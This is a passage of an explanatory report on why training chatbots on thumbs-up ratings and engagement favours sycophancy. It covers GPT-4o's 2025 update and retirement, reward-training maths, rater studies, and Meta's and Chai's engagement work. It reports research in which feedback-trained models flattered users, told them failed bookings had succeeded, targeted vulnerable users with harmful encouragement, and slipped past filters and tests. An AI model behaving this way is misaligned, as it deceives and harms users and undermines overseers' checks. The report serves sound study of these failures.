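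In its April explanation, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and let users choose among several personalities. In its May explanation, it promised to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testers more influence, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle changes and to explain known limitations.

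Long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval, and HH had done well at bringing users back daily, which reflects more than a single click. The May promises address the release decision more directly. Letting testers block a release would have mattered in April, provided that managers accepted their judgement against favourable numbers. OpenAI's release notes did begin to record smaller changes, such as a 12 May edit to GPT-4o's system instructions that concerned only image generation, but this doesn't establish whether the company kept its promises overall.

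### The model's withdrawal and the people who wanted it back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users found it cold, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In late September, some of these subscribers noticed that when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects, a different model answered even though they had selected GPT-4o. Turley explained that this was a safety measure. OpenAI had changed the configuration to limit when GPT-4o answered, and had left the model's weights unchanged.

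On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer versions offered more warmth and control over personality. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI also dropped the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then OpenAI faced lawsuits over users' deaths and mental breakdowns.

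The 0.1 per cent figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Even so, the figure could represent hundreds of thousands of people. One petition also objected to the figure because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically.

Users protested before and after the removal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some built their own substitutes. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). By 11 October the main petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures.

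Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. According to VentureBeat, an OpenAI employee argued that users' campaign to keep GPT-4o was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But people would also campaign for a model that had helped them, so we can't tell from the campaign whether GPT-4o was good for them. The campaign does show that some users valued the warmth that others had mocked in April, which helps explain how the update could have done well in an A/B test.

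The campaigners have gradually asked for less. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, or at least to promise not to delete them. That version is apparently the one OpenAI restored after the April update. 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded. OpenAI still offers developers two older versions, which it plans to shut down on 14 January 2027.

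## Why does training on user approval favour flattery?

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT-4o's training as just one of several reward signals. A standard result about reward training explains how such a minor signal can greatly change a model's behaviour.

### From reward to probability

If a training program pursued reward alone, it could push a model towards strange text that happens to score well. Companies therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The program then tries to maximise

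average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to each answer. It is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. The company chooses β (beta), the penalty for each unit of distance. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from the old one to increase the reward.

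If training finds the best possible trade-off, the new probability of each answer is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) ÷ Z(x).

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. The starting model gives that answer with probability π₀(y|x), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y|x). The answer's reward is r(x,y), and exp(r/β) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power r/β. Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula but defines β as the reciprocal of the β used here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.

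Suppose a user proposes a bad business idea and the model has two equally likely answers before training, one honest and one flattering. The honest answer scores 1 point higher on the main reward, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on the thumbs data, and β is 0.1. If thumbs make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the flattering answer gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points and loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it trails by 0.4. Dividing by β gives −4, so the ratio of flattering to honest answers after training is exp(−4), or about 0.018. The trained model therefore flatters about 2 per cent of the time.

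If the company raises the weight on thumbs to 40 per cent, the flattering answer gains 0.8 points from the thumbs data and loses 0.6 from the main reward, so it leads by 0.2. That lead makes it exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the honest answer, and the model flatters about 88 per cent of the time. The two rewards cancel out when the thumbs have a weight of one third, half that of the main reward, because the thumbs data favour flattery twice as strongly as the main reward favours honesty.

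| Weight on thumbs | Flattering answer's lead | Share of flattering answers, β = 0.1 | Share of flattering answers, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | 2% | 40% |
| 30% | −0.1 | 27% | 48% |
| 33.3% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | +0.2 | 88% | 55% |
| 50% | +0.5 | 99% | 62% |

Raising the weight from 20 to 40 per cent changes the flattering answer's lead by only 0.6 points, but it raises the odds of flattery about 400-fold. With β at 1, the same change would not quite double the odds, and flattery would rise from 40 to 55 per cent. Two companies using different values of β could therefore make the same change to their rewards and get very different models.

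The exponential comes from the penalty. Let p be the probability of the flattering answer and g the extra reward it earns over the other answer. Raising p adds reward at a constant rate, g. If the two answers were equally likely before training, raising p also adds penalty at the rate β × ln(p/(1−p)), where ln is the natural logarithm, and this rate climbs as p grows. Raising p stops helping when the two rates are equal, at p/(1−p) = exp(g/β).

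The effect also depends on how often the model flattered originally. If it did so only 1 per cent of the time, a 40 per cent weight on thumbs ratings would raise this to about 7 per cent, and a 50 per cent weight to about 60 per cent. A model that already flattered fairly often would need a much smaller weight to reach the same rate.

Real training only approximates this result, because it usually stops before reaching the best trade-off and a real model chooses among countless answers. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell whether the April update crossed such a threshold.

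### When agreement earns more reward

The example assumed that the thumbs data favoured flattery. Shapira and colleagues worked out when a reward learned from people's choices will favour it. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. By their first theorem, training increases agreement if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones.

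Because of the exponential, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh many poor ones. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 0, while nine in ten answers that agree score −1 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores +1. Agreement scores worse on average. If the starting model agrees half the time and β is 1, training reduces agreement to about 38 per cent. If β is 0.1, training raises agreement to more than 99.9 per cent, because the charming answers outweigh all the others. A company that compared only the average scores would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

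Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward back to the raters who compare answers. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they measured the raters' preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing the agreeing answer and the chance of choosing the correcting one. If the log-odds are positive on average, the reward model learns to score agreement higher on average, and training then makes the model more sycophantic, at least when the training is mild.

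This average is different from a majority vote. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs but only 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, they favour agreement in most pairs, yet the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative. A few pairs in which nearly everyone rejects the flattery can therefore stop the reward from favouring it.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. If the model can't reproduce them exactly, a further theorem shows that the conclusion still follows when the bias towards agreement exceeds an error margin. These are strong assumptions, but the researchers also tested the main prediction on real reward models.

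Researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

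This is good evidence for the mechanism, but training on human preferences doesn't inevitably produce a flatterer, since on most prompts the reward was higher for correcting the mistake. The researchers suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person is likely to hold the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

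### What raters choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of an answer predict that people will prefer it. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human choices, for 23 features such as truthfulness and friendliness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred, even with truthfulness and the other features held equal. But any single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

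*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined whether raters reward agreement when it is wrong. An AI grader rated answers on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether each user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered ratings across five countries to study differences in values.

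Much of this preference was for agreeing with people who were right. On valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

Whether people prefer flattery therefore depends on who rates the answers, what they are asked and which conversations they see, so it is too simple to say that models learn flattery because people like it. Even sensible ratings could teach a model to flatter, because a reward model trained mostly on examples of raters approving of warranted agreement may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training models on the datasets.

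### What flattery does to the people who like it

A rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question has much less at stake than someone asking about their own quarrel with a friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such conflicts with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

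People rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chats they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. But it left them feeling about 25 per cent more in the right than users of the disapproving chatbot, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50 per cent after a flattering one.

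In such a case, a thumbs-up shows that the user liked the answer, but not that they then didn't apologise. A company that trains on thumbs-ups would reward the answer for its appeal without learning about the damage.

However, the comparison responses were harsher than an ordinary honest answer. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may be because people disliked the scolding and it made them more apologetic. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right. The result is most convincing for the imagined disputes, where outside judges had at least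 agreed that the user was wrong.

### AI judges told to be supportive

Companies can also replace human raters with AI judges, which score answers against written criteria called a rubric. The user's vanity then no longer affects the score, but the rubric itself can reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

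The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with rubrics for 20 such values. They trained two versions for each value, one rewarded for showing it and one rewarded for showing its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the versions rewarded for a value agreed wrongly with users 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for the versions rewarded for its opposite. The gap was widest for supportiveness, where it was about 6 percentage points and grew throughout training.

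The three-point effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment still shows how someone with good intentions could write "be supportive" into a training rubric and get a model that corrects people less often.

The same study found a larger effect that involved no training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised wrongful agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question rather than to the extra text. The users were synthetic, and real memories may be sparser or messier, but the result makes it plausible that memory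 contributed to individual cases of flattery in ChatGPT, as OpenAI suspected.

### Flattery that was already there

Training on preferences may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage. Three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and validated people who asked for personal advice.

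Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training began. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase in any opinion score, 11.7 points for OLMo 3, came from a final training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

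The example answers are a likely source of the flattery. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied agreement with the user, and measured how strongly different training texts produced it. The example answers and the preference data produced it about equally strongly on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many example answers.

The evidence has two weaknesses. All three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and may not resemble the ones behind commercial chatbots. Many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the three models indirectly. A preliminary check on one dataset of human preferences did not support this possibility but could not rule it out.

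These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account of the April update. None of the three developers trained on thumbs-up clicks from the people who asked the questions, and GPT-4o was already flattering users before the update. In the formula, earlier training sets π₀, the starting probability of flattery, and the reward then multiplies it. A biased reward therefore produces more flattery in a model that has already learned an agreeable manner from its examples. There is still no direct comparison between one copy of a model trained on paid raters' choices and another trained on users' clicks.

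### A small group of exploitable users

The closest thing to such an experiment was published about five months before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models standing in for real users.

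In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. They gave it better ratings when it encouraged them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training. In another, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the failed attempt, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

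The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic, so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users and to behave properly with everybody else. It could also identify the vulnerable users when their descriptions contained other clues instead of mentioning gullibility.

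Such a small group is enough because the formula applies separately to each prompt, and a prompt can reveal who is asking. Suppose flattery scores 0.4 points lower than the alternative with 98 per cent of users but 0.2 points higher with the other 2 per cent, who are vulnerable to it. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to flatter or not. If the model can tell the groups apart, it flatters the majority about 2 per cent of the time and the vulnerable users 88 per cent of the time, yet its overall rate of flattery is only about 3.5 per cent. If it can't tell them apart, it flatters everyone about 2 per cent of the time.

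Among other remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the filter caught only the obvious deception. The model stopped lying and instead avoided bad ratings by subtly talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

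Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original because the tests lacked the cues that triggered its behaviour.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and used language models to write both the users' descriptions and their ratings. They got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights, so the behaviour was not limited to one model.

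### Better raters and explicit penalties

If biased approval is the cause, hiring better raters or subtracting points for flattery can help. The near-zero margin in Community Alignment suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters a good deal.

However, raters can only penalise mistakes they notice. Sharma and colleagues showed independent crowd workers pairs of answers to common misconceptions, one correcting the user and one agreeing persuasively. The workers, who had no internet access, usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices tried to repair faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which endorsed their misconceptions. They did significantly worse with that one, yet 71 per cent noticed no difference, and as a group they rated both equally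 helpful. Expert raters would do better, but a company can't have an expert review every conversation, and users' clicks are appealing largely because they are free.

Raters may also disagree about what counts as a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions in which some people complained about empty praise, while others who were lonely or dealing with trauma sought affirming answers. More careful rating won't resolve this difference, so a company has to decide which of these reactions to reward.

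An explicit penalty for agreeing with a false belief avoids some of this. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the worked example with a 40 per cent weight on thumbs, that penalty is 0.2 points, exactly the flattering answer's lead, but it only brings flattery back to the original 50 per cent. Reducing flattery to 2 per cent would require a penalty of 0.6 points. If earlier training has already made the model flattering, as Yang and colleagues found, preventing a further increase isn't enough.

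The penalty also needs a program that can recognise when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. That is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for a one-sided account of a divorce. Shapira and colleagues warn that such a detector will make errors and that training may exploit them, much as the booking model got around its filter.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy for flattery in personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check against. The model identifies the other people affected by a user's plan and predicts which answers each of them would accept. If someone asks whether to have an AI write their conference reviews, for example, those people include the researchers whose papers are under review. Training then favours answers that everyone would accept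 over those that anyone would veto.

On statements of intent to cause harm, the method cut the rate at which models endorsed the user's plan from 34.4 to 3.4 per cent. On Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the person asking, it cut the rate at which models sided with that person from 75 to 34.1 per cent. The method needs no human raters, but the researchers trained and tested separately on each type of question, so the results may not carry over to other conversations.

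## What changes when a chatbot is trained to keep people talking?

A thumbs-up records what someone thought of one answer. Companies that run social chatbots often care more about whether the person writes back or returns the next day. These companies can also train a chatbot on that behaviour, and researchers at Chai and Meta have published accounts of doing so.

### Choosing replies on the Chai app

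Chai is an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how they made its chatbot more engaging in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They started with the open model GPT-J 6B and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had led to bland replies. They also trained a second, much smaller model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. They needed no human raters for this because the app's records already showed which reply came just before each user left. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to every message, and the app sent the one the smaller model scored highest.

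Chai trained a separate model to pick the best of the chatbot's candidate replies. With 24 million replies as training data, this model made conversations about 50 per cent longer without any change to the chatbot's own weights.

A thirty-day test compared different training targets for the small model. Training it to predict whether the user would continue made conversations 23.6 per cent longer and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12.1 per cent. Training it to predict whether the user would accept a reply without asking for another made conversations only 3.6 per cent longer but raised that share by 24.7 per cent. Users were apparently more likely to return to a chatbot that avoided bad replies than to one that prolonged the chat, so conversation length can be a poor guide to whether users want to come back.

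The paper is visibly a draft, with the letter X in place of some numbers. It does not measure whether the longer conversations helped or harmed users.

### One round of Meta's training cycle

Meta wanted to raise engagement on its AI characters, many of which users create themselves. Engagement describes days of use, so nobody can calculate it from a single reply. Nie and colleagues therefore trained a reward model as a proxy for it, and kept retraining the model as new data came in.

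The team sampled conversations from the latest release and dropped near-duplicates. At least 10 per cent of the sample had to be opening exchanges, and no character could supply more than 3 per cent. Annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then picked the more engaging of two replies. Some had their own chats with the characters and compared two replies at every turn. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies.

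The team first used the reward model, trained on these choices, to select training examples. Existing models wrote several replies to a real user's message, and the reply the reward model scored highest became an example if its score was high enough. The team trained a new chat model, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to imitate these examples and others covering safety and general skills. A short round of training on pairs of better and worse replies fixed urgent problems with safety and style.

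The last training step was reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for moving too far from a reference model. It optimised only the next reply in a stored conversation and did not simulate what came after. In the seven-day A/B test that followed, about 10 per cent of traffic went to the new model and another 10 per cent stayed on the old one.

### Measuring breadth and depth

Breadth is the average share of test days on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all.

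Suppose a week-long test has three users. Ana chats every day and sends 140 messages, Ben chats on one day and sends 10, and Carla never opens the app. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 1/7 and 0, or 38 per cent. Depth is 150 messages divided by two active users, or 75. If Ben had stayed away, breadth would have fallen to 33 per cent, but depth would have risen to 140. A company that looked only at depth could therefore mistake the loss of its casual users for success. Depth would also rise if Ana sent twice as many messages, whether she was enjoying herself or neglecting her sleep.

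The table gives results for the eight versions Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. The last two columns give the reward model's win rate, which is how often it scored the new model's reply above the old model's reply to the same prompt. "User prompts" come from the public's conversations, and "internal prompts" come from those of Meta's staff and contractors.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
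|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's count of seven successes out of eight is correct for each measure separately, but only six versions raised both measures. Both gains were statistically significant in four of those six.

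Some of the gains came from adding pictures rather than from training on engaging conversation. Version 9 let users ask a character for a picture, and Meta credits that feature with a 1.7 per cent rise in breadth, nearly all of that version's gain. In version 10 the model began sending pictures unasked when it predicted that they would enrich the chat, and Meta calls this the main reason for that version's improvement.

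Still, the training clearly worked as intended. In a separate A/B test, Meta used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model, one on conversations from the latest release and one on older conversations. The copy trained on the newer conversations had 10.6 per cent more depth. Both copies started from the same weights, so the difference must have come from the training data.

### Why version 12 failed

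The reward model scored Version 12, released in November 2024, above its predecessor on 70.7 per cent of user prompts, the highest rate of any version. But people who got it sent fewer messages, and breadth of engagement barely changed.

Over-optimisation can happen because a reward model only approximates what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives, but the outputs match people's real preferences better only for a while, and then often get worse.

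Meta's figures show that a reward model can be accurate on only a narrow range of conversations. Its model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices 72.5 per cent of the time on the newest batch of stored conversations in that data, but only 56 to 58 per cent of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Reinforcement learning moves the chat model towards replies that are new to the reward model, whose high scores for those replies may be little better than guesses.

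Version 12 won on only 43.7 per cent of the internal prompts. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the user conversations the reward model was based on, instead of improving generally. They decided to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning sign, and to keep win rates below 65 per cent and ideally near 60.

They write that later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14 exceeded it, reaching 68.1 per cent on user prompts, and had the largest breadth gain. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. In these data, the gap is the better warning. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But one clear failure is too few to show where a safe limit lies.

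Repeating the cycle should help, because each round trains the reward model on replies from the newest chat model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, especially when they retrained the reward model on all the preferences collected so far, but some remained after the fourth round. Their chat model had only 410 million weights, so the results are a rough guide to Meta's model, which has 70 billion.

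Even a perfect reward model would only have predicted what people find engaging. Meta recognised version 12 as a failure because users wrote less, so a version that led lonely people to write twice as much would have counted as a success.

### Why thumbs and replies make poor rewards

Meta could have rewarded the model directly for thumbs-up clicks and continued conversations, without using annotators, but Nie and colleagues judged these signals unfit for reinforcement learning because a model could raise them in ways that had little to do with good replies. In a small study, predictions of the two signals did generally match the main reward model on which versions were better.

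Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and then rewarded the final answer, so the predictor learned to score long answers above questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team compared this with the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Ratings also differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could predict ratings well from the type of conversation. Its predictions could also reflect the user's earlier mood rather than the latest reply.

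The team still used the two predictions as extra scores when choosing which replies the next model would imitate. This is safer than reinforcement learning because it can only pick from a few replies written by existing models. Reinforcement learning can keep changing the model until it produces whatever replies the predictor overrates.

Another technical choice could have changed which conversations the characters were trained on. The reward model tended to give long conversations lower scores. When the team chose difficult training prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times as often as they should have. The team switched to picking prompts whose replies varied most in score.

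An earlier study by researchers at Meta and New York University found that a chatbot sent more controversial and unfriendly messages when its replies were chosen to get an answer. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) had Meta's BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and sent the one most likely to produce a chosen reaction. When that reaction was any answer from the user, the share of controversial messages rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent. The researchers suspected that the chosen replies provoked people into answering. Human judges did not prefer these replies to the original chatbot's.

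Selecting instead for a joyful answer of at least five words cut controversial messages to 8.5 per cent and unfriendly ones to 6 per cent, and the judges significantly preferred these replies. The chatbot was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of signal. Controversial messages are not necessarily harmful, and the researchers note that avoiding controversy could also prevent serious discussion, for instance of social injustice. But this is the most direct evidence here that rewarding continued conversation can make a chatbot less pleasant without making people like it more.

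### What Meta tracked

The share of replies from Meta's characters with positive sentiment rose from 47.3 per cent in version 1 to 63 per cent in version 8, and the share free of moralising rose from 76.3 per cent in version 4 to 94.9 per cent in version 11. Much of this change came before the public launch, so it probably reflects the annotators' choices and the team's targets more than the behaviour of ordinary users.

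Many people would welcome fewer lectures from a chatbot, but the sentiment measure can't distinguish kindness from flattery, and Meta did not track sycophancy. It tracked reply length, lists, emoji, needless refusals, stock phrases, disobeyed instructions, replies in the wrong language, and scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. None of these measures covered loneliness, dependence, sleep or time spent with other people.

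That omission is striking because Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being". They knew of research on the subject, since they cite a study of ChatGPT users' emotional well-being and a classification of harmful behaviours by companion chatbots. A seven-day test would also have been too short to detect dependence that develops over months.

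Meta had a substantial safety process. Its system rejected any new character that failed a required safety rule, and human reviewers examined doubtful cases. Classifiers blocked unsafe messages and replies during chats and screened the conversations used for training. Before release, a new model had to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The paper reports how often needless refusals occurred, but not how often unsafe replies got through.

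Such checks can stop a reply that breaks a content rule, if the rule is sensible, but they are not designed to detect when many individually acceptable replies keep someone awake every night.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives a reason to look for that kind of harm. Some participants had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.

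These are correlations, and people already attached to a chatbot may write more and invite such replies. But a program can use a correlation to predict continued conversation, whatever its cause. If declarations of love reliably precede long conversations in the program's data, it will probably score them highly, and a chatbot trained on that score could learn to declare love more often. Neither Chai nor Meta has published a test of whether this happened.

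### Does a warmer manner make a model less accurate?

A company that wants people to return may also train its chatbot to sound like a friend. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) examined how this affects a model's answers, but did not measure whether warmth keeps people talking.

They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly, with more empathy and validation but the same facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The original and warm versions of each model answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

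The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, and warmth training raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

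Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Meta used the same kind of test to check that its characters had kept their general abilities. Version 14 scored 84.5 per cent on one of them, compared with 83.6 per cent for the Llama model it was built on. That test does not measure whether the model had become more likely to agree with a user's mistakes.

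Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model through its system prompt to be warm also raised errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause. They trained three small models on conversations from the same public collection without changing the replies. The Llama model's truthfulness score fell from 74 to 65 per cent, the same drop as after training on warm replies. Across the three models, training on the unaltered replies often did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. The researchers blame the mismatch between casual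 conversations and factual tests.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and tested only models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which may be easier to damage. The cold versions had already shown that larger models could learn from such conversations without losing accuracy. The sycophancy test also left almost no room for the Llama model to get worse, because the model gave the sycophantic answer more than 96 per cent of the time before the training.

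Shi and colleagues' second experiment supports the case against indiscriminate warmth. They trained the same models on material closer to the tests, with replies that were either always warm or matched in tone to the task. Constant warmth lowered a measure of honesty in all three models, from 50 to 27 per cent in Llama. Matching the tone to the task lowered it less in two models and raised it in the third. Warmth therefore probably does some harm of its own, though part of the 7.4 points may be damage that any retraining would cause, particularly in the smallest model.

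*FIGS* (2026) found the same problem in eight more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made seven significantly more likely to fail to give emotional validation when it was due. The researchers also tried a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth on four of the models, and two still had the same side effect.

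## What went wrong when xAI changed Grok's instructions and features?

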